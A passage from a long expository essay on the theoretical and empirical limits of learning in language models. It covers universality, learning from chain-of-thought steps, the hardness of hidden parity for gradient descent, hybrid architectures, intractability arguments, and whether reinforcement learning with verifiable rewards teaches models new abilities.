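But the learner still has to find a program that fits, and trying them all would mean testing up to 2^8001 candidates. Without a limit on running time, no algorithm can always find a short program with a small error. So the examples can contain enough information to identify the right program even when no practical method can find it.

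### Universality is common

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks. They kept the random weights fixed and trained only an encoder, which turned the symbols of the Lag system into inputs for the network, and a decoder, which turned its outputs back into symbols. With this setup, networks above a certain size could apply all 1,857 rules correctly. This worked for transformers and also for recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. They conclude that a language model can be universal before any training, and that training makes it more "programmable", meaning that users can more easily get the computation they want, in this case by asking in English.

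Finding the code is a kind of training, so the result may be partly due to the encoder and decoder. Either way, universality cannot explain why LLMs in particular would become generally intelligent, because a Lag system is universal too, like the counter machines described earlier, and it is only a lookup table with 1,857 lines.

The same objection applies to their conclusion that when a model fails at a computable task, one can in principle blame the prompt. Some input would make a random network do the task too, but we wouldn't say that the network had the ability and was just badly prompted. When the prompt has to contain the program, as in the construction by Qiu and colleagues, the ability comes from whoever wrote the prompt.

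Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. Gemini could in principle run a chess program by applying the 2,027 rules one at a time. It would play excellent chess, though extremely slowly, without using anything it had learned about chess. People who say training could make a model intelligent presumably don't mean that the model could follow instructions for simulating another intelligent system.

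Programmers can even put a program into a transformer's weights with no training. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou and colleagues (2023) chose weights that turn a transformer into a simple computer whose input holds both instructions and data. In March 2026 Percepta described a way to compile a program interpreter into the weights. According to @austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, Percepta's design greatly speeds up the lookup of earlier tokens, so the transformer can run millions of correct steps in seconds. This makes universality much more practical, but only for tasks that people already know how to program.

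AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, shows how much an engineer's choice of algorithm can matter. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these judgements to explore possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. The network learned its judgements by playing against itself, but engineers programmed the tree search. A universal network could in principle carry out the search internally, but it might do so very inefficiently. It would be using parallel hardware to imitate a step-by-step machine, which would in turn imitate a search that could have examined many branches in parallel.

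The example shows that a network's ability to represent an algorithm gave DeepMind no reason to rely on training to find it. It does not show that training could never discover tree search. AlphaZero already had a search built in, so training put little pressure on the network to develop its own. An LLM agent could also write a search program and run it.

### Learning from every step

A theorem in Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) comes much closer to the missing step, because it is about learning. Malach proves that for any function a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a linear next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. A linear predictor has no attention and no hidden layers. With only two tokens, 0 and 1, it multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds up the results and writes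 1 if the total reaches a threshold.

In a single step, such a predictor cannot even compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1. Suppose it outputs 1 exactly when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ *c*. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so *c* must be positive. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be at least *c*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at least 2*c*, which is greater than *c*, so the predictor wrongly outputs 1 for the input (1, 1).

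One intermediate token solves the problem. The predictor first writes a token *a*, which is 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 as its answer if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*a* ≥ 1. Both steps are linear, and together they give the right answer for all four inputs.

Malach's proof does this for entire computations. It turns the Turing machine's run into a circuit in which each gate applies a linear rule of this kind. Each training text consists of an input followed by the output of every gate in order. To learn the rule for the tenth gate, the learner looks at that gate's inputs and output in each text. Standard methods, including gradient descent under some further conditions, can efficiently find a linear rule from such examples. The trained predictor then writes the gates' outputs in order, and the last one is the answer.

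Malach also tried the idea on multiplication. He trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention on texts that spelled out each step of multiplying two four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of a sample of new problems exactly right, whereas other researchers had found that GPT-4 got 5.3%. GPT-4 had no comparable training on this task, so the scores are weak evidence of which network is better. But they show how much a crude network can learn when the data contain every step.

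The training texts may, however, have to be very long. Malach defines "length complexity" as the smallest number of tokens with which a given kind of predictor can compute every function in some class. Using fewer tokens can make learning harder. Suppose the task is to tell whether a fixed but unknown selection from 100 bits contains an odd number of ones. A predictor that combines two bits at a time needs up to 99 steps, while one that combines ten at a time needs at most 11. But learning which bits to combine means choosing among about 5,000 pairs for the first predictor and about 17 trillion sets of ten for the second.

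Someone also has to supply the steps. For multiplication, a short program can print them. In Malach's general proof, the training texts likewise come from running a predictor that already computes the function. Applying the proof to AGI would require complete records of an AGI's internal computation, and anyone who could produce those would already have an AGI. Malach concludes only that if some program could realise AGI, then training a simple predictor on the right data could in theory do so too. He grants that such data "might be costly, or even impossible" to acquire.

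Human writing, the obvious substitute, leaves out most of the steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares a mathematics student who sees only a master's polished proofs with one who also sees the master's false starts and abandoned approaches. Most published mathematics shows only the polished proofs. Even a mathematician's rough notes do not record what happened in their brain between one line and the next.

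Later theorems show that learning from complete steps can take far fewer examples. Malach's proof uses a separate predictor for each position in the text, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of steps. Joshi and colleagues use the same predictor at every step, as real LLMs do. To learn a Turing machine with *S* states, their method needs on the order of (*S* log *S* + log(1/δ))/ε examples, however long the machine runs.

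The learner does little more than copy. The training text for each step gives the machine's state, the symbol under its head and what it did next. The learner has a built-in procedure for working out which symbol is under the head, so it only has to fill in a table with 3*S* entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. In effect, the demonstrations contain the program, apart from any entries the machine never used.

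Hanneke and colleagues proved that the number of examples need not grow with the number of steps for any class of predictors with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, then found a simple method that needs close to the fewest possible examples when the vocabulary is small. It trains several predictors on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. Twenty-eight predictors are enough for a chain of a million tokens and a 1% chance of failure.

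All these results assume that the demonstrations are complete and free of errors, and that the learner's class of predictors contains the rule that produced them. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning from final answers alone can be computationally infeasible even for linear predictors. Progress since 2023 has therefore reduced the number of demonstrations a learner needs, but somebody still has to provide them.

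### Who has to prove what?

Carlini accepts that someone who promises a machine that can do everything people can do ought to show that it is possible. But he also asks critics to name a specific thing that LLMs will never do, and to admit that they were wrong if a model later does it. Writing in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, he listed several supposed limits and what had become of them:

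| Supposed limit | What had happened by March 2025 |
|---|---|
| LLMs cannot generalise from a few examples | OpenAI's o3 had solved ARC-AGI puzzles from fewer than four examples each, at great expense |
| LLMs cannot do better than their training data | Models trained on chess games between weak players had learned to play better than those games |
| LLMs cannot reason beyond a fixed number of steps | Chains of thought let models take many more steps |
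| LLMs cannot produce new knowledge | Carlini thought this might be the last barrier, but found it hard to say what counts as new |

Models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so on an ordinary reading of "new" they have passed the last of these too. Carlini had made the same kind of mistake. Around 2021 he was fairly sure that next-token prediction would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs or give a model any internal picture of the world.

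This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain they have found a permanent barrier, but it is weaker evidence that there is no barrier. Carlini chose the examples, and in some cases a model passed the supposed limit because developers had changed the method, for example by training models to write out their reasoning. Such cases count against the view that no LLM-based system can reach AGI, but they fit the view that scale alone will not be enough.

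Carlini still expects something fundamental to get in the way, though he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. He also points out that progress can stop without reaching any physical limit. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, and an observer in the mid-1960s might reasonably have expected a Moon base soon. Within about five more years the share had halved, and nobody has built a Moon base since, though no law of nature forbids one.

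Anyone who says that no system built on an LLM can ever reach AGI has to prove that it is impossible. Universality shows that the architecture alone cannot justify that claim, and critics have not supplied another proof. But people who say that training will succeed have to show that it can find the right weights from data that somebody can provide. Malach's theorem shows this only where the data include every step. Nobody knows how to write down the steps for most of what people can do, so the case for LLMs depends on how much gradient descent can learn without them.

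## Can gradient descent find what the network could represent?

Gradient descent does not always find weights that solve a task, even when the task is simple and such weights exist. The standard example is hidden parity. Each input is a string of *d* random bits, and someone has secretly chosen *k* of the *d* positions. The label is 1 if the bits in those positions have an odd sum and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has the label 1, because 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is odd. The learner sees many labeled inputs and has to label new ones.

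A transformer can easily represent the solution, and Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) describe one that does in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. An attention layer averages the *k* secret positions with equal weight, which gives the share of them that contain a 1. A small network with 4(*k* + 1) hidden units, or 204 for *k* = 50, then maps each possible share to "odd" or "even". The averaging is essential because a transformer whose attention always picks out a single position cannot compute parity for inputs of every length, as Lin and Barcelo (2025) explain in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*.

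### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

With *d* = 100 and *k* = 50, there are about 10^29 possible subsets, and any wrong subset, even a nearly correct one, predicts no better than chance. Suppose a learner has found 49 of the 50 positions and predicts the parity of those. Its prediction is right when the missing bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it is right exactly half the time.

This leaves gradient descent with almost nothing to follow. Write the bits and the label as +1 and −1, so that the label *y* is the product of the secret bits. Let *f* be the network's output, *g* the rate at which *f* changes with some weight, and E the average over all inputs. If the error is ½E[(*y* − *f*)²], its gradient for that weight is

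E[*f* *g*] − E[*y* *g*].

Only the second term, which measures how strongly *g* correlates with the secret parity, depends on the secret. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so *g* cannot correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most E[*g*²]. With 10^29 subsets, the typical signal is therefore at most about 3 × 10^−15 times the size of *g*. Rounding to 32 bits causes much larger relative errors, up to 6 × 10^−8. An estimate from *B* random examples also has an error of about 1/√*B*, so the signal would stand out only with around 10^29 examples.

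Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, give a formal version that builds on earlier work by Wies and colleagues. A learner may request the gradient at any weight settings, with the number of requests polynomial in *d*, and each answer may contain an error of about e^(−*d*/3). For almost every secret subset, the resulting predictor is right barely more than half the time. Kim and Suzuki extended this result from the average over all inputs to a finite training set. The proof assumes an adversary who chooses the errors to hide the signal, which ordinary rounding does not do.

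The same reasoning applies to any learner in Michael Kearns's statistical query model. Such a learner never sees individual examples, but it can query the average of any bounded quantity calculated from the input and the label, and each answer is accurate to within some tolerance τ. Each answer about a parity can rule out at most about 1/τ² subsets. With a tolerance of one in a million, that is 10^12 subsets per query, so searching 10^29 subsets takes about 10^17 queries. Gradient descent on large batches is roughly a learner of this kind, because a gradient is an average over examples.

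Parity is easy for a learner that treats the examples separately. Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns are whether each position is secret. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs slightly more than 100 examples and about a million operations when *d* = 100. Kim and Suzuki point out that stochastic gradient descent can therefore solve parity too, but the known proof uses a network designed to run such an algorithm. So the difficulty comes from learning by averages, and a human mathematician who recognised the equations would not face it.

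### Learning from written steps

Kim and Suzuki then add intermediate results to the training data. They take *k* to be a power of two, pair up the secret bits and write down the parity of each pair. They repeat this with the results until one is left. Eight secret bits take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 steps. The model learns to predict each result from the correct earlier ones, which is called teacher forcing.

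Each step now depends on only two earlier values, and finding one of them is already useful. Suppose the next result is *ab*, in the +1 and −1 notation. At first the model attends to all *d* bits equally, so it works with their mean, *m*. The gradient for its attention to bit *j* depends mainly on the average of *a* × *b* × *m* × *j*. This average is 1/*d* if *j* is *a* or *b*, and 0 for every other bit, so it identifies the two correct bits. With *d* = 100, the signal for each of them is 0.01.

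A single gradient update is therefore enough to learn any hidden parity, as Kim and Suzuki prove. If the model has to build on its own earlier results during training, the number of updates it needs grows only logarithmically, as long as extra data let it check the intermediate steps. Their simplified transformer has one layer, and the part that multiplies two bits is fixed in advance, so training only has to find where to attend.

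In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) trained a more ordinary four-layer transformer. Its inputs had 100 bits, of which 50, 75 or 90 were secret, and each written step added one secret bit to a running parity. Accuracy on new inputs reached 100% even with 50 secret bits, the case with the most possible subsets.

The number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly changed with *k* when the steps added the secret bits in the same order in every example, but it grew almost in proportion to *k* when each example used its own random order. With a fixed order, the change between steps 6 and 7 always equals the same secret bit, so a learner can compare it with each of the 100 input bits. A wrong bit matches by chance half the time, so 20 examples would usually be enough to rule out every wrong bit for all 50 steps. With random orders, the steps show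 only how many of the secret bits are 1.

Written steps can help even when they contain many mistakes. Suppose each of 50 steps goes wrong with probability ¼ and each error carries over into later steps. The final answer is then almost exactly a coin toss, so the labels alone are useless. But Joshi and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm can still recover the secret subset from the steps, using about four times as many examples as it would need without errors. This improves considerably on the theorems that assume perfect demonstrations.

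Correct steps from different people can be a bigger problem. Joshi and colleagues consider two sources that give the same answers but reason differently, each of which is easy to learn from alone. If it is hard to tell from a question which source would have answered it, learning from the combined data can be infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, even if every training example is labelled with its source. A fairly small set of one source's solutions would be enough to learn from, provided they covered a representative sample of questions. This may be part of why developers put so much work into filtering solutions and rewriting them in a uniform style.

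In all these cases, as in Malach's theorem, whoever wrote the steps already knew the secret. The experiments therefore show that gradient descent can learn a method from a teacher, but not that it can discover one.

### Taking the steps away again

A model that has learned a task with written steps can sometimes learn to do it without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained transformers to follow simple machines through 15, 20 or 25 steps. Most of the machines were counters that add a number at each step and start again from zero on reaching some limit, as a clock does at 12. Four-layer models failed when trained only on the final state, but learned easily when the training text contained every intermediate state. Tsilivis and colleagues then removed the intermediate states one by one as training continued. Many of these runs produced a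 model that gave the right final state immediately, but most of the others ended up guessing.

For hidden parity, they prove that this procedure works on a simplified one-layer transformer. The transformer first learns to write the running parity. After *k* phases of training, each with one fewer written step, it computes the whole parity in a single pass and is right on every input. The total time is polynomial in *d*. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers with several layers, removing the steps in large groups. For 64 secret bits, this takes six stages, compared with 63 when removing one step at a time. Both proofs fix parts of the network in advance and round the attention weights to whole numbers between stages.

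So gradient descent reaches weights that it could not find by training directly on questions and answers. Whether it can find a solution depends on the task, the architecture, and what it trains on along the way. When direct training fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that a network cannot learn something.

The shortened method can be less reliable than the original. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested their models on sequences whose numbers tended to add up to unusual totals, models that wrote out their steps did almost as well as before, but those that had learned to answer directly often did much worse. They had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only for typical sequences. Counters with a prime limit, such as 11 or 13, were also harder to learn this way than those with a limit of 14 or 15. This may be because a network can count to 15 by keeping separate counts up to 3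 and 5, but 11 and 13 can't be split this way.

For some tasks, the model has to keep writing out its steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied a task similar to the five people changing chairs, with lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Small transformers trained with written steps solved lists of every length. Without steps, they did well only on short lists. Adding layers raised the length at which they failed but did not prevent the failure. The obstacle is probably the model's fixed depth, as it was with the chairs. Parity is different, because one pass can compute it but direct training cannot find the weights.

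He and colleagues also took open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and erased their chains of thought before they answered. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. The models clearly used what they had written. But nobody knows how many of these problems a single pass could solve, and a model that has learned to rely on a chain of thought may do badly without one even if it could have learned to solve the problems directly.

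### Which functions training prefers

Few useful tasks contain a secret subset, so researchers have looked for broader accounts of what transformers learn easily. One account is based on sensitivity, the number of positions in an input where changing one bit would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. The parity of a whole 101-bit string has a sensitivity of 101, while a majority vote among the same bits has a sensitivity of only about 8, because one bit changes the result only when the vote is very close.

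Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), proved that transformers which compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. Attention averages over many tokens, so changing one token usually shifts the result only slightly. The network needs finely tuned weights to turn such small shifts into opposite answers, and a slight change to those weights spoils the function. Gradient descent takes noisy steps and tends to settle where small changes to the weights do little damage, so it is more likely to find less sensitive functions. Writing out intermediate steps helps because each step depends on only a few tokens.

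Lintilhac and Shaikh reach a related conclusion in another way. Any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities of different subsets of those bits, and its degree is the size of the largest subset in the sum. They study an idealised learner that fits its training data with small weights and is little affected by changes to them. Their bound on the learner's error on new inputs grows with the number of parities and the cube of the degree. Even for a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit inputs, the bound is informative only with thousands of examples. It also applies only to a learner that has already fitted its data, so it cannot explain why gradient descent fails to find a solution.

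Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a different measure, globality, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). A task's globality is the smallest number of tokens a learner must consider together to get useful information about the answer, assuming it already knows how often each token occurs. Suppose a text lists 20 links between 20 points in random order, and the links form either one loop of 20 or two loops of 10. Any nine links are statistically the same in both cases, so the globality is at least 10. Abbe and colleagues concluded from experiments, and from proofs under additional assumptions, that transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks of high globality from scratch. Extra room for intermediate tokens did not help unless the training data showed what to write there.

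A task can be hard by one measure and not by the other. The parity of a whole string has the lowest possible globality, because the number of ones determines it, but the highest possible sensitivity. Neither measure therefore fully explains what transformers can learn.

These preferences also help explain why models often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on. Many functions agree on all short inputs but differ on long ones, and the training data do not determine which one the model learns. Hahn and Rofin used sensitivity to explain why transformers that learn parity on short strings have trouble with longer ones. Even when a model writes out its steps, it has to find the right place to read from as the text grows. Abbe and colleagues therefore made each step depend only on the question and the previous state, so that a late step looks like an early one. On some arithmetic tasks,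 their models then handled inputs up to six times longer than those in training. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, relative positional encodings also helped models handle longer inputs.

A preference for insensitive functions probably helps with much of ordinary language, where changing one word of a long review rarely changes whether it is favourable. It helps less with programs and proofs, where one wrong symbol can ruin the result. The preference makes direct answers to such tasks harder to learn, but it doesn't rule out the ability, because current models write out their reasoning for them.

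### Do more expressive architectures learn better?

If some tasks are hard to learn because a transformer can represent them only awkwardly, a more expressive architecture might learn more from the same data. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this at a realistic scale in *Olmo Hybrid*. They started from Olmo 3, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers process the text in order and update a fixed-size memory after every token, which makes them good at tracking a series of changes. The remaining attention layers can look up details from earlier in the text.

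The combination can do things that neither part can do alone, if the usual conjectures about circuits hold. One test task is to follow a program that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. Small hybrid models solved this task almost perfectly at every length tested, up to 128 swaps. Pure transformers and pure Gated DeltaNet models got worse as the programs got longer.

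The hybrid also learned ordinary language more efficiently. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and reached the same error on web text with 35% fewer. After a second stage of training, it beat Olmo 3 in every category of the main set of tests. On four further tests that were not used to develop Olmo 3, it was clearly better on two and slightly worse on the other two, which covered programming and mathematics.

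Because the two large models differed in some details of training, Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller ones under matched conditions. They fitted the error *L* of each architecture to the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.22 + *B*/*D*^0.22,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a clear difference given the uncertainty, while the differences in *E* and *A* were not. At these values, the hybrid needs a little over 40% fewer tokens to make the last term equally small. A fit that also let the exponents vary projected that the transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, though the largest models in the fit had only about 1 billion.

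Merrill and colleagues explain this with a simple model of learning in which language consists of many separate tasks, some common and some rare. In this model, an architecture that can represent a task compactly needs fewer examples to learn it than one that has to memorise individual cases. Their own results make this explanation doubtful. They trained a version of the hybrid without negative eigenvalues, which let the memory swap two stored values. That version was much worse at tracking long series of swaps, but on ordinary text it improved with scale about as well as the full hybrid. The gain may therefore come from some other property of the new layers.

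Whatever its cause, the gain is roughly what up to twice as much data would provide. That is worth a lot of money, but it does not suggest that attention had kept language models from learning some essential part of intelligence. The result is also not a reason to abandon language models, because a developer can adopt the new layers and keep training the model to predict the next token.

### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

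In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made the far more general argument that no feasible method, including gradient descent, can learn human-like behaviour from data. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

They give the engineer generous conditions. The engineer can draw as many examples as time allows of situations paired with what people do in them, and the examples contain no errors. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. The proof then runs as follows:

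1. Suppose some method could always do this in polynomial time whenever a suitable program exists.
2. Consider a source of examples that meets one of two conditions: either some program of length at most *K* fits it perfectly, or no such program does better than chance.
3. To find out which condition holds, run the learning method and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, the first condition holds. Otherwise, the second does.
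4. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a fast way of telling these conditions apart would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
5. Almost no theorist believes that such algorithms exist, so the learning method presumably does not exist either.

The proof's weak point is the source of the examples. Hirahara's result concerns methods that must succeed on every source, including ones constructed to be hard, while an engineer needs a method that succeeds only on human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He argued that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. The repair would also have to consider which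 solutions a particular learning method tends to find, since a method that fails on some sources may still do well on human behaviour.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human. If examples can come from arbitrary sources, the same steps would show that learning to recognise cats in photographs is impossible, yet neural networks have done it for years. The proof also requires only that the program do noticeably better than chance. Language models already predict what people write far better than that, so at least this part of human behaviour is not a hard case.

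Worst-case theorems can still be useful. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that critics often fault results like theirs for not reflecting how hard practical problems are, but they reply that such results help identify what makes learning feasible. The theorems on hidden parity do this well. They show that learning is difficult because a partly correct solution scores no better than a wrong one, and that the remedy is to show the steps. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, does not show that any human skill is harder to learn than another.

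Human learning is also a reason to doubt that worst-case hardness applies to skills that people have. Children learn to talk, and some later learn to prove theorems, within a few decades and from limited experience. Some physical process can therefore learn these skills in a feasible amount of time. Evolution shaped the brain beforehand, but it also had limited time and worked by trial and error, so evolution and human learning together are still an example of feasible learning. They do not show that gradient descent can do the same from random weights and a large body of text.

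People could not learn hidden parity on 100-bit strings by looking at examples until the pattern became familiar either. They would need algebra or a computer, and a language model can use both. With most skills that people do learn by practice, each improvement brings some reward. Someone who knows a tenth of a language's vocabulary, for example, understands more than someone who knows none of it. Teachers and textbooks also break the harder parts into steps. Gradient descent is most likely to struggle on tasks with neither advantage, such as a long proof that is worthless until it is complete and whose key idea nobody has written down. A model would then have to find useful steps by trying them and checking what they lead to.

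## Can learning from rewards go beyond imitating human text?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from what happens. Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to invent the method, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. He gave his reasons in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

### Sutton's objection and Patel's reply

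In the first stage of its training, a model learns what people wrote in a given situation. Sutton objects that this gives it no way to tell what the right thing to write would have been. He holds that an intelligent system has goals and learns which actions achieve them. Predicting the next token is not a goal in this sense because it changes nothing in the world. The training text continues the same way whatever the model predicts. Without a goal, an output can be judged only by how close it is to what a person would have written.

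Patel replied that imitation gives a model a useful starting point, because a model that has read many solutions will solve some new problems, and developers can then train it on those successes. Sutton rejected this too, saying that prior knowledge must be a first guess at some truth that one can check later, and that next-token prediction contains no truth about what one should say.

That answer is weak, because someone who has memorised thousands of chess games without knowing how to win has no goal either, but will play much better than a random player as soon as somebody explains checkmate. Similarly, Patel thinks in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that it hardly matters whether we call the base model's habits knowledge, so long as they help it start learning from real successes. Models trained with rewards had by then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical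 Olympiad, and Patel argues that nobody could have achieved this starting from random weights.

Sutton's argument from history is better. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" observed that general methods that make better use of computation keep outperforming methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers can always start with human knowledge and add learning later, but that in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and others overtake them. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go from human games, and AlphaZero became stronger without them. Patel answers that AlphaGo was already better than any human. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which an economy may need before it can build solar panels.

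Go also differs from language in a way that supports Patel's argument. When two beginners play each other, one of them wins, so AlphaZero could learn from its first games. A network with random weights that chooses among 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. AlphaZero's success is therefore little reason to think a system could learn to prove theorems without first learning from people.

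Sutton still considers large-scale pretraining and LLMs a "dead end" for superintelligence, MIT's student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported after a lecture he gave in May. But in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough and put the skilful use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He saw no reason in principle why prior knowledge and learning should conflict.

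In both interviews he treated mathematics as a special case because its rules are known, so a system can work out where each step leads. In most of life, it has to learn what its actions will do. He told Patel that a system working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. His complaint that LLMs have no goal therefore applies to base models, but not in the same form to models trained with rewards.

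### How RLVR works

RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, one round of training on a problem goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
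3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. A gradient step makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so a bad step in a successful attempt becomes more likely too. Patel points out that the model learns about one bit from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

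If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from are therefore the least useful for training.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how rare rewards become as solutions get longer. If a solution takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the whole attempt succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. For 40 steps and *p* = 0.5, that is about once in 10^12 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the first reward would take about 30 years.

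With *p* = 0.9, the same problem yields a success about once in 68 attempts. This is the best case for Patel's view, because imitation only has to make each step somewhat more reliable for the model to start earning rewards, without teaching it to solve the whole problem. But at the same *p*, a solution of 400 steps would still succeed only about once in 2 × 10^18 attempts.

Sutton's remedy for rare rewards is a value function, a learned estimate of how well things are going. A chess program that captures a piece can raise its estimated chance of winning and reinforce the capture before the game ends. He expects the same method to work for a goal that takes ten years, such as building a company. But a learner that has never succeeded at anything similar has no evidence on which to base its estimates.

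### Does RLVR teach a model anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem, but a pass@256 of 92% (1 − 0.99^256).

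Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and after training it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming, and mathematics problems with pictures. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The models trained with rewards did better with one attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models they were trained from overtook them on every mathematics test, and the other two subjects showed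 the same trend. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

The gap grew with more training. These are the scores of a 7-billion-weight model on competition problems that Yue and colleagues had kept out of its training:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
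| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of these.

Changing the algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including PPO, which trains a network to make the kind of estimates Sutton recommends. None brought pass@1 within 40 points of the base model's pass@256. Making the trained model's output more random, to match the base model's variety, closed only part of the gap.

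Distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight model trained on the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its own base model at every value of *k*. The smaller network could therefore represent better ways of solving the problems, but RLVR had not found them. Yue and colleagues think that the base model's habits make sensible attempts likely, but that an attempt that departs from those habits usually turns into nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model close to what it already does.

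The study is strong evidence about RLVR as researchers used it on small open models in early 2025, but weaker evidence of a permanent ceiling. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration, or many rounds of interaction with an environment might do more. Making an old ability reliable can also produce a new one. If a task requires solving ten problems in a row, a base model that solves each of them 5% of the time would complete the task about once in 10^13 attempts, which is effectively never. A trained model that solves each of them 90% of the time would complete it in 35% of attempts, and could then earn rewards for the longer task too.

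### Correct reasoning and lucky answers

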